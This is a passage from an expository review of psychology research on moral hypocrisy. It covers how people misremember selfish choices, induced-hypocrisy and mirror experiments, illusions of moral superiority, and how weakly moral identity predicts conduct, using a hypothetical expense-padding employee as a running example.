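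The six studies that Gino did not collect have a different problem, because a memory can feel dim and still be accurate, and only one of the nine studies tested accuracy. In that study, one of the six, 88 people read a story about a chemistry exam and imagined themselves as the main character, who either cheated or didn't. A week later they judged 18 statements about the story as true or false. Those who had imagined cheating got 14.37 right on average, and the others got 15.23, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.049).

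Another team repeated this study in 2018 with 228 people, then with 232, and then with 228 more who read a new story about a driver who damages a parked car. They found no significant difference in any of the three studies, and in two of them, people who had imagined doing wrong remembered slightly more. So there is no good evidence here that people forget the facts of their wrongdoing, although all of these participants only imagined it. The memories may still feel fainter, which wouldn't erase Marta's false claim but might make it easier to reinterpret.

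### Remembering it as kinder

Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, studied real choices instead. Each participant decided five times what percentage of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger, with a different stranger each time. They then spent about five minutes on a number test, which pushed the choices out of short-term memory. The researchers then asked them, without warning, what percentage they had given on average, and paid them for an accurate answer. The researchers recruited 3,190 people for five experiments and analysed 2,235 of them. They excluded the rest mostly for failing comprehension checks or doubting the set-up, but the key results were the same when they included everyone.

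In the first experiment, with 109 people, the stingier half remembered giving more than they had and the more generous half showed no clear error, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Carlson and colleagues suspected that they should have grouped people by whether they gave less than they thought was fair, rather than by how much they gave. Someone who gives 40 percent but thinks half is fair has more reason to misremember than someone who gives 20 percent and thinks that is fair. In the remaining experiments, they therefore asked people what share would be fair before having them choose how much to give.

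| Experiment | People analysed | Gave less than they called fair | Memory error of those people (*d*) | Memory error of the others (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, laboratory | 234 | 69 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 3, online | 604 | 143 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 4a, online | 709 | 231 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4b, online, with amounts fixed in advance | 579 | 217 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Here *d* compares what people recalled giving with what they gave, and a positive value means they recalled giving more than they did. Only people who had fallen below their own standard reliably overestimated what they gave. Those who gave little and thought it was enough remembered the amount accurately. This helps answer the objection that researchers often judge participants by rules the participants reject, because this comparison used each participant's own standard.

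The error is far from universal. In the third experiment, only 64 of the 143 people who fell short misremembered their average. About two-thirds of those 64, or roughly three in ten of the 143, remembered themselves as more generous than they had been.

### Telling a motive from a poor memory

None of this yet shows that people misremember *because* they want to think well of themselves. People who have forgotten a number will guess, and the obvious guess is what they normally do. Suppose a woman thinks 40 percent is fair, gave 25 percent and can't remember the amount. If she usually acts on her standards, she will guess about 40 percent even if she has no wish to flatter herself.

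If people guess in this way, a woman who thinks 40 percent is fair but gave 55 should remember giving less than she did. Experiments 2 and 3 included 276 people who had given more than they called fair, and on average they remembered correctly. Their errors were about as likely to be too high as too low. This is probably the best evidence for a motive, since people who exceeded their own standard have nothing unpleasant to forget.

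Carlson and colleagues also tested whether the choices themselves were hard to remember. In experiment 4b, they told a new group that the amounts had been set in advance, and each person moved a slider to the five percentages that someone in experiment 4a had freely chosen. In this group, 181 people copied someone who had fallen below that person's own standard. The free choosers had recalled giving more than they had (*d* = 0.42), but the people who copied them made no significant error (*d* = 0.11), so the amounts themselves did not cause the free choosers' error.

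The last row of the table is harder to explain. It groups the people in experiment 4b by their own standards instead of by whom they copied. The 217 who had to give less than they thought fair still remembered giving more than they had, even though they had not chosen the amount and so should have had no motive to misremember it. Guessing would produce the same error. Carlson and colleagues reply that some of these people felt responsible anyway, perhaps because they had moved the slider. The error was *d* = 0.50 among the 79 who reported any responsibility and close to zero (*d* = 0.05) among the 138 who reported none.

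This is weaker evidence for a motive than it seems, because people sorted themselves into those two groups, which may differ in other ways. They also rated their responsibility after the memory test, and remembering that they had passed on a decent amount may have made them more willing to take responsibility for it. A better design would randomly assign people to choose or to copy, and ask about responsibility before testing their memory.

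Some participants may have lied about their generosity rather than misremembered it, and someone who lies may still have an accurate opinion of herself. The researchers argue that lying is unlikely, because participants were anonymous, lost money for wrong answers and knew that the researchers could check. But in the first two experiments, people got the full bonus of five Swiss francs if their answer was within 10 percent of the truth, so rounding up a little did not reduce their bonus. In the third, every percentage point of error did. The error among people who had fallen short was smaller in that experiment, but it also differed in being online and for much smaller sums.

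Self-signalling alone could not explain how a whole population comes to overrate itself. If at least part of the memory error is sincere, it offers one explanation, because people can reason correctly from flattering memories and still overrate themselves. But these errors arose within minutes and over small sums. Carlson and colleagues point out that people may well remember serious wrongs, or wrongs that others witnessed.

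### Advisers who forget in both directions

In *The Psychological Consequences of Advice Giving* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), students at a Chinese university acted as advisers and chose which of two pieces of advice to give a client. In one example, the first option paid the adviser 6 tokens and the client 32, and the second paid the adviser 5 and the client 36. The generous choice cost the adviser one token and gave the client four more. In another version, the same gain for the client cost the adviser four tokens. After about eight minutes of solving mazes, the advisers saw the same options again and tried to recall what they had recommended.

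The first study (103 people) mixed choices where being generous meant a small sacrifice with choices where it meant a large one. The second (105) had twelve small-sacrifice choices, and the third (111) had twelve large-sacrifice ones. Advisers who had mostly been selfish remembered giving more generous advice than they had. Across all three studies, the odds of misremembering a selfish choice were about two and a half times as high when the sacrifice would have been small. Wang and colleagues think this is because keeping one token is harder to justify than keeping four when someone else loses four either way.

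Some generous advisers remembered themselves as more selfish than they had been, but only when generosity was expensive. In the third study, the 16 people who had given generous advice at least eight times out of twelve underestimated how often they had done so. Wang and colleagues suggest that these people regretted losing the money and so remembered giving up less, but the researchers didn't measure regret.

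Ordinary forgetting could produce much of this pattern. If every adviser misremembers one choice in four at random, an adviser who was generous in 2 of 12 cases will on average recall being generous in 4, because she has more selfish choices to misremember than generous ones. An adviser who was generous in 10 cases will on average recall 8. The first will seem to remember herself too favorably and the second too harshly, though neither has a motive to do so. Carlson's experiments had a milder version of this problem, since people who gave nothing can only misremember giving more, but the results held when those people were left out.

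Guessing could also explain the effect of cost. An adviser who has forgotten a choice might reason that she would surely have given up one token to give somebody four, but probably not four tokens. She would then misremember her selfish choices more often when generosity cost less, and her generous choices more often when it cost more. Both happened. Wang and colleagues accept that such guessing might explain the generous advisers' errors, and it seems to explain the selfish advisers' errors equally well. They also didn't pay people for accurate recall. Nor did they ask people what they considered fair, so they couldn't compare people above and below their own standards, as Carlson and colleagues did.

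Advisers who gave more generous advice rated themselves as more moral, with a correlation of 0.27 across the three studies. This might mean that selfish advice lowers people's moral self-image, or that people with a lower opinion of themselves give more selfish advice. The advisers rated themselves before the memory test, so the results can't show whether a flattering memory later restores a person's self-image.

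### Seeing inconsistency in others first

People can remember two things and still fail to compare them. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people used a six-point scale to rate five pairs of moral cases that were equivalent in the respects that should matter. They rated the two cases in a pair differently 62 percent of the time. The inconsistency was milder than this figure suggests, since a one-point difference counted and the average difference was only about one point out of a possible five.

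Everyone then rated the cases again. One group saw them separately, as before, and reduced their total inconsistency by 23 percent on average. A second group saw each pair side by side and reduced theirs by 38 percent. A third group also saw their earlier ratings and had to say whether these were consistent. They reduced their inconsistency by 48 percent, but the gain over the second group could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). Across all groups, people fully resolved 46 percent of their inconsistencies and left 30 percent unchanged.

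People who admitted being inconsistent corrected themselves more, but some admitted it and changed nothing, while others changed their ratings without admitting it. The side-by-side result gives some indirect support to Batson's idea that people avoid comparing their actions with their standards, but these people were only rating cases and had no conduct of their own to defend.

*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, both samples representative of the UK population. In both experiments, people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in another person's judgments than in their own. This is separate from the double standard in judging acts, because participants were assessing whether two judgments were consistent, not how bad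 an act was. The first experiment found the same difference for non-moral judgments, which suggests that protecting a moral self-image is at most part of the reason.

The second experiment tested three explanations:

- People may be motivated to find their own judgments consistent. Having to account for one's judgments to others is supposed to weaken this kind of bias, so the researchers varied whether people had to. It made no difference.
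- People may put less effort into checking themselves. They did spend significantly more time on the other person's judgments, but this explained only a fraction of the difference.
- People may have too little insight into the other person's reasons, and so miss a distinction that would make the judgments consistent. If so, they should have been less confident when assessing others, but the researchers found no support for this, using confidence as a rough stand-in for insight.

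That leaves most of the effect unexplained. The first test also can't rule out an unconscious motive, since someone who sincerely believes her judgments are consistent has no reason to revise them when she has to defend them. Luptakova and colleagues think their result fits the idea that checking for moral consistency works best as a social activity. If so, colleagues who knew about both Marta's expenses and her report on the trainee could notice the conflict well before she did.

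Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, argue that people sometimes know a moral preference is shaping their beliefs and approve of its influence, so pointing out the bias would not tell them anything new.

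## Experiments that make people face the gap

Suppose the accountant puts Marta's doubtful claims next to her report on the trainee and asks her to read both. She might stop padding her claims. She might decide that a little padding is normal and that she was too hard on the trainee, which would lower her standard. She might explain the evidence away, for example by insisting that she mixed up two trips. Or she might read both and change nothing. Only the first response would save the firm money, but lowering her standard would also end the conflict, because she would no longer be breaking a rule she accepts.

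Researchers have arranged such confrontations with mirrors, speeches and strangers in the street. They found all four outcomes, sometimes two in the same person.

### In front of a mirror

Batson's team suspected that people who override a private coin toss stay comfortable by not comparing what they did with what they think is fair. A mirror should make that comparison harder to avoid, because people who can see themselves tend to notice where they fall short of their standards. In a 1976 experiment by Diener and Wallbom, making students self-aware reduced their cheating on a test.

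In their 1999 paper, Batson and colleagues had participants assign the two tasks while sitting at a mirror. Among those who tossed the coin, roughly 85 percent ended up with the better task when the mirror faced away, much as in the earlier studies, but only 50 percent did when it faced them, as expected from a fair coin. Those who tossed in front of the mirror rated their decision 8.80 out of 9 on average, and this time the rating seems deserved. The mirror had less effect on people who skipped the coin, 62 percent of whom took the better task.

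The exact match with a fair coin is partly luck. If ten people tossed the coin in front of the mirror, the same number as in the 1997 study, five wins would fit any true rate between about 19 and 81 percent. No team seems to have repeated the experiment directly. *Employee's lying behavior and the role of self-awareness*, a later laboratory study, advises managers not to rely on employees' self-awareness and to hold regular ethics workshops as well.

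Batson's next experiment supports that advice. When the researchers did not bring up fairness before people chose, the mirror no longer made them fairer. Instead, people facing the mirror adjusted their standards to fit what they did, and they behaved less morally than people without one. Self-awareness improved conduct only when people already had the standard in mind. If Marta thinks hard about her expenses without thinking about honesty, she could end up convinced that the rules are petty.

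### Recommending what one does not do

One way to make sure that people have a standard in mind is to have them state it. In a method called *induced hypocrisy*, people recommend some conduct to others, usually in public, and then list occasions when they failed to follow their own advice. Aronson, Fried and Stone (1991), in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, tried this with college students, who became less inclined to deny their own risk and more inclined to use condoms. To measure behaviour as well as intentions, Stone and colleagues (1994) gave students the chance to buy condoms. Those who had recorded a video speech in favour of condoms and then listed their own lapses bought more than students who had done only one of these things or neither.

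In *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992) tested the method in the showers of a campus recreation centre. Some people answered questions that reminded them of the water they had wasted, some signed a public appeal for shorter showers, and some did both. A researcher then secretly timed their showers. According to Stanford SPARQ's *Revealing Hypocrisy Boosts Water Conservation*, a summary for practitioners, people who did both showered for an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds, compared with 5 minutes in the control group. People who did only one took about 4 minutes, so either step alone produced most of the saving.

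Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* and found that the procedure increased both intentions and behavior. Including unpublished studies reduces the risk of publication bias, but nine are too few to remove it.

The increase in behavior is harder to interpret. Only a minority of studies measure behavior, as Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2022) point out in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, and those that do often measure something other than the conduct people had just confessed to. In *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy*, Fointiat (2008) had French students argue for obeying traffic rules and list their own offences. She then asked whether they would hand out road-safety flyers, but did not measure whether they drove more slowly.

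Mauduy and colleagues measured both kinds of response. Their 80 white students read that most fellow students rejected discrimination, recalled times when they had avoided or criticized a foreign person, and said how long they would hand out flyers for an anti-discrimination group. Then they played a computer ball game with three supposed students, one of them Black. The control group offered an average of 10.5 minutes of flyering, while students who had read that their peers neither approved of nor practised discrimination offered 45 minutes. In the game, those students made 32.4 percent of their throws to the Black player, compared with 29.8 percent in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. They did include the Black player sooner and hesitate less.

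This resembles moral cleansing. It counts as a change in conduct, but Marta could do the same by volunteering to run the firm's ethics training.

### Why recommending and recalling go together

Recommending honesty would not trouble Marta, because she believes in it and tells every new hire so. Recalling the taxi claim might not trouble her either, if she thinks of it as an adjustment. The method has her do both within a few minutes, so that she has the standard and the lapse in mind together. She would also find it hard to call the standard petty or dispute the evidence, two of the easier ways to explain away the conflict, because she has just defended the standard and supplied the evidence herself.

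Mauduy and Mange (2023), in *Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm*, cite Priolo's meta-analysis as showing that people who only recommend a standard end up no different from a control group. Recalling lapses alone, however, can change both intentions and behavior, according to Priolo and colleagues. Some people presumably supply the standard themselves once they start listing their lapses. A later meta-analysis still found moderate effects when the procedure stated the standard strongly, and weak or non-significant effects when it did not.

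Fointiat's own results show how fragile the combination can be.

| What the students did | Volunteered to hand out flyers |
|---|---|
| Nothing beforehand | 4 of 25 |
| Wrote an essay for the traffic rules | 6 of 24 |
| Wrote an essay, then listed their offences | 8 of 24 |
| Argued for the rules as a group, then listed their offences | 14 of 22 |

Among students who wrote essays, listing offences produced two more volunteers. The number of volunteers rose sharply when students listed offences and made the case together, but no group made the case together without listing offences, so the discussion alone may have caused the increase.

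Researchers also disagree about why the method works. The original explanation is that people are restoring a self-image that their lapses have threatened. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, a preprint with five studies and 774 participants, argues that people are bringing themselves into line with what others expect. The effect was larger among people with stronger beliefs about the social norm. Priolo and colleagues could not settle whether the procedure makes people uncomfortable, because too few studies had measured discomfort. If the preprint is right, the method might get Marta to file honest claims without ever lowering her opinion of herself.

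### Caught with a banknote

People in most of those experiments knew that they were taking part in a study. In *To Steal or Not to Steal*, Gavreliuc, Gavreliuc and Semenescu (2022) observed people who did not. On a street in Timișoara, Romania, a poor-looking man of about 65 pretended to accidentally drop a banknote, which was a photocopy of a note worth between 1 and 500 lei (20 cents to 100 euros). Of the 587 passers-by who picked it up, 219 kept it. The share who kept it rose with the value, from 26 percent for the smallest note to 54 percent for the largest.

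About ten seconds later a second member of the team stopped them, explained the experiment and politely asked for the note back. Of the 219 people, 198 returned it. Three of the 108 people holding 50 lei or less refused, compared with 12 of the 61 holding 500 lei.

Their explanations were much less repentant. Thirty-eight people (17 percent) admitted that they had done wrong. Another 101 (46 percent) gave cynical answers, such as that everyone cheats or that only a loser would give money back. Gavreliuc and colleagues read these answers as attempts to save face, but in terms of the four outcomes, the answers look more like a lowered standard. Fifty more people gave excuses the researchers classed as absurd or incoherent, which comes closer to explaining the evidence away. So most of the people who corrected their conduct did not admit it was wrong. People who had kept the note also used about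 twice as many words to explain themselves as people who had returned it unprompted (27 on average, compared with 14).

The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that facing the gap changed anyone. The team confronted everybody who kept a note, so there is no comparison group, and people may have handed it over because a stranger had seen them take it. By then they knew it was an experiment, and some may have realized that the note was a copy. The researchers think nobody used that as an excuse, yet they list "I knew it was a worthless piece of paper" among the absurd explanations. They didn't measure discomfort or self-image. Gavreliuc and colleagues cite a study with a comparison group, in which fare-dodgers who had just paid a fine behaved more honestly than those inspectors had not caught.

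### Teaching people about the bias, or making them answer for it

Catching people one at a time takes a lot of work, so an organization might prefer to warn everyone in advance or make them justify their decisions. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tested both remedies in preregistered studies, reported in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*. The self-interest bias is people's tendency to judge a wrongdoer's character more kindly when the wrong has benefited them.

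In the first study, with 668 people, explaining the bias eliminated it. In the next three, with 2,239 people, holding participants accountable for their judgments made no difference. A last study, with 641 people, found no evidence that education and accountability together reduced the bias. That is a little odd if education works by itself, and it leaves the first study as the main evidence that education helps. People who have just read about a bias can also guess what result the researchers want.

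The finding that accountability failed is easier to believe because Luptakova's team got the same result for moral inconsistency. But Lu and colleagues caution that their version of accountability involved no outside scrutiny or consequences. Marta would have more reason to worry if an accountant could refuse to pay her. All five studies measured how people judged someone else, so they don't show whether a lesson about self-serving judgment would make people's own claims more honest.

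| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Batson and colleagues, mirror, fairness mentioned first | Result of a private coin toss | Conduct changed |
| Batson and colleagues, mirror, fairness not mentioned | Choice of task, view of what is fair | Standard lowered |
| Aronson and colleagues | Denial of risk, intention to use condoms | Less explaining away, better intentions |
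| Stone and colleagues | Condoms bought | Conduct changed |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Length of shower | Conduct changed |
| Fointiat, individual essays | Offers to hand out flyers | Little or no change |
| Mauduy and colleagues | Offers of time, throws in a ball game | Conduct changed in part |
| Gavreliuc and colleagues | Returning the note, reasons given | Conduct changed, but most lowered the standard or explained the act away |
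| Lu and colleagues, education | Judgment of a wrongdoer | Judgment changed |
| Lu and colleagues, accountability | Judgment of a wrongdoer | Nothing changed |

### How long it lasts, and who looks away

Most of these experiments ended within the hour, but Mauduy and Mange followed up after a month. They had asked one group of French ninth-graders to explain why adults at school disapprove of bullying, and another to explain why society does. Both groups then recalled times when they had watched bullying and done nothing. A third group went straight to the questions, which all three groups answered, about what they would do next time. Immediately afterwards, the two groups that had recalled their passivity were more willing to defend a victim, and the trend across the three groups had an estimated strength of 0.39 standard deviations. A month later it was 0.23, still significant. The study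 measured the stated intentions of 191 pupils in eight classes and did not observe whether they stepped in. One trial with college students did find less risky sexual behavior two months after a motivational session on condoms.

The effects also depend on researchers keeping people's attention on the comparison. When the mirror was turned away, most people who lost the toss overrode it. In the experiments on chosen ignorance, many people declined to look. Induced hypocrisy draws on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, and *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* explains that he made such avoidance one of the theory's premises. He thought people avoid information and situations that would sharpen a conflict they already feel. The street experiment fits this premise, since 17 of the 21 people who refused to return the banknote walked on, giving no reason beyond something like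 being in a hurry.

People who cannot avoid facing the gap may still resolve it without changing their behaviour. Mauduy and Mange warn teachers to steer pupils towards helping after the exercise, because some may otherwise come to accept having stood by. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?*, a longer version of the dictator-game research on coin tosses, reports that hypocrisy fell when people became collectively aware of how common it is.

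The number and seriousness of a person's offences also seem to matter. Fointiat mentions another of her experiments, in which induced hypocrisy had no effect on people who recalled many serious offences. The simple self-signalling model predicts something similar. Clinical work on moral injury also describes how grave wrongs can overwhelm people instead of improving them. If Fointiat's result holds up, the method works better on someone like Marta in her first year of padding claims than after ten years of it.

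## Surveys: how moral people think they are, and whose self-image predicts their conduct

Marta's good opinion of herself is common. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked nearly 300 online workers how well 30 traits described them and the average person, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). The workers' mean rating for "honest" was 5.93 for themselves and 4.44 for the average person. For "deceptive", it was 2.07 for themselves and 3.34 for the average person.

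Ten of the traits concerned morality, ten concerned agency, meaning competence and drive ("knowledgeable", "lazy"), and ten concerned sociability ("warm", "rude"). People rated themselves above average in all three areas, but most strongly on morality (*d* = 1.34, against 1.14 for agency and 0.62 for sociability). Here *d* is the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and their ratings of the average person, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.34 means that about nine people in ten rated themselves as more moral than the average person. But people rated themselves below average on the word "sociable" itself (4.31 against 4.99).

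Tappin and McKay also review older surveys. In a sample of 187,957 people from 11 European countries, people thought words like "honest" and "faithful" described them better than words like "clever" and "wise". People's tendency to rate themselves above others may shrink with age for some other traits, but for moral traits it stays large throughout life. The prisoners who rated themselves more honest than the average community member fit this pattern.

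Moral traits are easy to claim because they are desirable and vague. Marta can call herself honest by counting the gift she sent back and leaving out the taxi, but she could not claim to speak Portuguese by choosing her evidence the same way.

It is possible for most people to be better than average. If one person in ten lied constantly and the other nine never did, those nine would be more honest than average. So the fact that most people place themselves above average doesn't show how many of them are wrong.

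### Separating a defensible rating from an inflated one

People also have a good reason to rate strangers less favorably than themselves. They know less about the average person than about themselves, and a cautious rating of someone unknown stays near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay adapted a three-step method to estimate how much of the claimed advantage such caution can justify.

First, the researchers used everyone's ratings of how desirable each trait is to measure how flattering each set of ratings was. They calculated how many points a person's ratings rose for each extra point of desirability. Someone who gives every trait the same rating scores 0, and someone whose ratings match desirability point for point scores 1. For moral traits, people's ratings of themselves scored 0.76 on average, and their ratings of the average person scored 0.21.

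They also measured how typical people were by comparing each person's self-ratings with the group's average self-ratings. For moral traits the figure was 0.85, where identical ratings would give the maximum of 1. Nearly everyone had described themselves in much the same way, as honest, fair and loyal.

People can reasonably use themselves as evidence about strangers, giving that evidence less weight the less typical they are. Tappin and McKay reversed this calculation to find the highest self-rating that a person's rating of others could justify, and counted anything above it as inflation. For example, someone who rates the average person at 0.21, in a group where typicality is 0.85, can justify a self-rating of 0.21 / 0.85, or about 0.25.

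| | Morality | Agency | Sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Rating of the average person | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| How typical people were | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Highest defensible self-rating | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Inflated part (from unrounded figures) | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| People who inflated | 90% | 81% | 50% |

People rate themselves as more sociable than others, and caution about judging strangers justifies the whole gap, because people differ so much in sociability that a person's own warmth is a poor guide to a stranger's. Half of the participants rated themselves more favorably than this caution justified and half less favorably, as one would expect from errors in both directions. Caution justifies almost none of the gap when people rate themselves as more moral than others.

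The method compares ratings only with other ratings, never with conduct, which limits what it can show about hypocrisy. Suppose everyone at a firm pads their expenses, but rates their own honesty 6 out of 7 and the average colleague's 4. The method would correctly find that people overrate their own honesty. It would find the same if nobody padded their expenses and the 6s were accurate, but everyone was too suspicious of their colleagues.

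Tappin and McKay acknowledge that self-ratings may not reflect a person's real character. They argue that so many kinds of behavior can count as moral that most people's claims to be moral are about equally legitimate, and that the mistake is in not judging others as generously. They add that this mistake might be useful. Trusting a dishonest stranger can be more harmful than distrusting an honest one, so it may be prudent to assume that strangers are only moderately good.

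If the illusion exists because it makes people feel good, people who inflate themselves more should have higher self-esteem. This was true for agency and sociability (*r* = 0.30 and 0.25), but not for morality (−0.02). People who described themselves as more moral did have higher self-esteem (0.34). So self-esteem seems to be related to how moral people think they are, and not to whether they also think less of other people's morality.

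### Whether feeling superior goes with acting better

In two preregistered studies, Tappin and McKay compared the inflated part of people's ratings of their own morality with how they behaved in games for small sums of money (*Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*).

In the first study, one player could send any part of 20 cents to a second player. The researchers tripled whatever the first player sent, and the second player decided how much to return. The amount sent measured trust, and the share returned measured trustworthiness. On average, the first players sent about 13 cents and the second players returned 35 percent of what they received. In the other study, a dictator game, people had 30 cents to share with a stranger and gave away about 10. Feelings of moral superiority were unrelated to trust, trustworthiness or generosity.

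Each of the three tests had nearly 370 people, enough to detect a correlation of 0.15 at least 80 percent of the time. Bayes factors gave moderate support for no relation between feeling morally superior and behavior in the games. A weak relation remains possible, and the games involved only pennies, but people who felt far superior clearly did not behave much better or worse.

This makes sense because people's moral self-ratings differ so little. When almost everyone claims to be very honest, differences in how superior people feel come mainly from how low they rate others, so the measure may be closer to cynicism than to self-regard. Cynicism can also go uncorrected, because people who refuse to trust a stranger never learn that the stranger would have been honest, while those who do trust sometimes find out they were wrong.

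### How much being moral matters to a person

Other surveys ask how much people care about being moral, called *moral identity centrality*, instead of how moral they think they are. The standard questionnaire comes from Aquino and Reed's *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002). They first asked 228 business students to list the traits of a moral person, then merged the 376 different answers into 19 traits. They kept the nine that at least 30 percent of the students had mentioned: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind.

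Some of these are odd choices, since a dishonest person can also be hardworking and friendly. Aquino and Reed did not mean the list to be complete. They assumed that a few moral traits would bring to mind the others that each person cares about.

People who fill in the questionnaire imagine someone with the nine traits and then rate statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". EMERGE, a collection of questionnaires at the University of California, San Diego, lists the items. The statements measure two things:

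- *Internalization* is how important the traits are to a person privately. A typical item is "I strongly desire to have these characteristics."
- *Symbolization* is how much a person displays the traits in public. Typical items concern wearing clothes, reading books or joining organizations that identify one as having them.

Marta would presumably score high on internalization, because she very much wants to be honest and can complete the questionnaire without saying whether she is. If she also chairs the firm's charity committee, she may score high on symbolization too.

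The two parts of moral identity, internalization and symbolization, predict somewhat different conduct. According to *How relevant for you is to be a moral person*, a validation of the Polish version of the scale, both parts predicted self-reported volunteering in the original studies, but only internalization predicted actual donations. Later results have been less consistent. *Moral Identity and Subjective Well-Being* cites work in which symbolization mattered for charitable giving and internalization did not. It also cites a finding that symbolization is more closely linked to good deeds that will bring recognition, especially among people for whom moral traits matter little in private.

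### What a correlation of 0.22 amounts to

Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior*, pooled 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behavior, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.25. When a study reported the two parts of the moral identity questionnaire separately, Hertz and Krettenauer used only internalization, which usually predicts behavior better. Their estimate is still the standard one, and *Development and Validation of Engineering Professional Moral Identity Measure* (2026) relies on it for the general finding.

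A correlation of 0.22 means that about 5 percent (0.22 squared) of the variance in conduct goes with differences in moral identity. If both measures follow bell curves, about 57 of every 100 people in the upper half on moral identity act better than the median person, compared with 43 of every 100 in the lower half. With no correlation, it would be 50 in both halves. A common shortcut adds half of the correlation to 50 percent for the upper half and subtracts it for the lower half, which gives 61 and 39, but this is only right when both measures are yes-or-no categories.

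An employer who hired only from the upper half would therefore do slightly better than one who hired at random. This is much closer to version B of the auditor's table of expense claims, where self-ratings carried no information, than to version A.

Hertz and Krettenauer point out that a correlation of 0.22 is about the average size of effects in social psychology, and no larger than those for other predictors of moral conduct. A similar analysis of children and adolescents found a correlation of 0.18 between their conduct and the emotions they expected to feel after doing right or wrong.

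The link also depends on how researchers measured conduct. The last column is calculated from the correlations, again assuming bell curves.

| Measure of conduct | Correlation with moral identity | Better than the median, upper half against lower half |
|---|---|---|
| People's own reports of what they had done | 0.25 | 58 against 42 |
| Reports by other people | 0.25 | 58 against 42 |
| What people said they would do | 0.19 | 56 against 44 |
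| Observation, for example in an experiment | 0.17 | 55 against 45 |

People who call themselves moral probably also exaggerate their good deeds, which would partly explain why moral self-image correlates less with observed conduct than with self-reported conduct. But the correlation is the same when other people report the conduct, which suggests another explanation. Someone who reports on their own or a friend's past behavior draws on months or years in many situations, while an experimenter usually sees one act. A single act is a noisier measure, which would lower the correlation. The differences in the table were also only marginally significant.

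The weakest link, 0.11, came from ten studies that measured moral identity through reaction times or brought it to people's minds. The studies that brought it to mind come closest to testing whether moral identity causes good conduct, and their weak results fit the failure of the Ten Commandments reminder. Moral identity and good conduct may also be linked because people who behave well come to see morality as part of who they are.

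The drop from self-report to behavior is steeper for religion. *A meta-analysis of religious prosociality* combined 89 samples and found that religious people were somewhat more helpful and honest by their own account (*r* = 0.15), but hardly more so when researchers measured their behavior (*r* = 0.04). Here too, one proposed explanation is that laboratory tasks measure the relevant conduct poorly.

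Hertz and Krettenauer think their result puts the research on hypocrisy into perspective. If people only ever wanted to appear moral, those who care most about morality should not act any better than the rest. But the result doesn't show that hypocrisy is rare, because we would expect a weak positive correlation if some people want to be moral and others only want to appear so.

### Who has the larger gap

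A low average correlation could come from combining people whose self-image predicts their conduct well with people whose self-image is misleading. *Seemingly Moral, But Isn't* (Pu, Liu and Jiao, 2026) cites a 2007 study by Reynolds and Ceranic, who surveyed more than 500 students and managers. When there was no strong agreement about what was right, people who saw themselves as moral went to extremes, such as never cheating or regularly cheating. A plausible explanation is that a strong moral identity makes people act on their own judgment, even when they have judged that cheating is fine. If Marta is sure that padding makes up for unpaid overtime, caring about morality would not stop her.

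Concern for reputation may also matter. *Being good to look good* draws on 2004 interviews with 34,323 people in 25 countries, who said how wrong they found acts such as making a false insurance claim and how often they had done such things. People who valued helping and understanding others judged the acts more harshly, and this link was somewhat stronger among those who also wanted respect and admiration. They also reported fewer offences of their own, but because the interviews were face to face, it is unclear whether they had committed fewer or only admitted fewer.

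Two experiments from the same paper, which Young (2023) describes accessibly in *People who say they hold strong moral values often downplay their own*, tested double standards directly. In the first, 198 mostly Dutch students read about misdeeds such as sharing confidential information about a project, and imagined that either they or a co-worker had done it. The students most sensitive to injustice blamed themselves more than the co-worker if they cared little about their reputation, but blamed the co-worker more if they cared a lot about it.

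In the second, 301 Americans either divided $10 between themselves and someone else or watched another person do it, choosing between $5 each and a split of $8 and $2. About two-thirds of the dividers chose the fair split, and people with a stronger moral identity chose it more often, regardless of how much they cared about their reputation. But people with a stronger moral identity also found a selfish split less acceptable in others than in themselves, particularly if they cared about their reputation.

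The second experiment has a flaw that could produce this pattern without any bias. The people who took $8 chose to, so they were presumably those who saw least wrong with it, while the people watching were not selected this way. The selection would be stricter among people with a strong moral identity, because more of those who thought the selfish split was wrong would have avoided it. Nobody chose the misdeed in the first experiment, so it does not have this problem, but the students only imagined the misdeed.

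Pu and colleagues found a similar double standard in China. They asked 885 people how acceptable three misdeeds were when committed by themselves or by someone else. Participants were more lenient towards themselves, especially those with a strong moral identity. In a second study of 660 people, half wrote about themselves in moral words, as in the licensing experiments, and this produced the same pattern.

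Moral identity also raised people's standards overall, so a wider double standard doesn't have to mean worse conduct. Suppose people with a weak moral identity rate the acceptability of their own padded claim 4 out of 7 and a colleague's 3.5, while people with a strong moral identity rate their own 3 and a colleague's 2. The second group's double standard is twice as large, but they judge themselves more strictly than the first group judges anyone.

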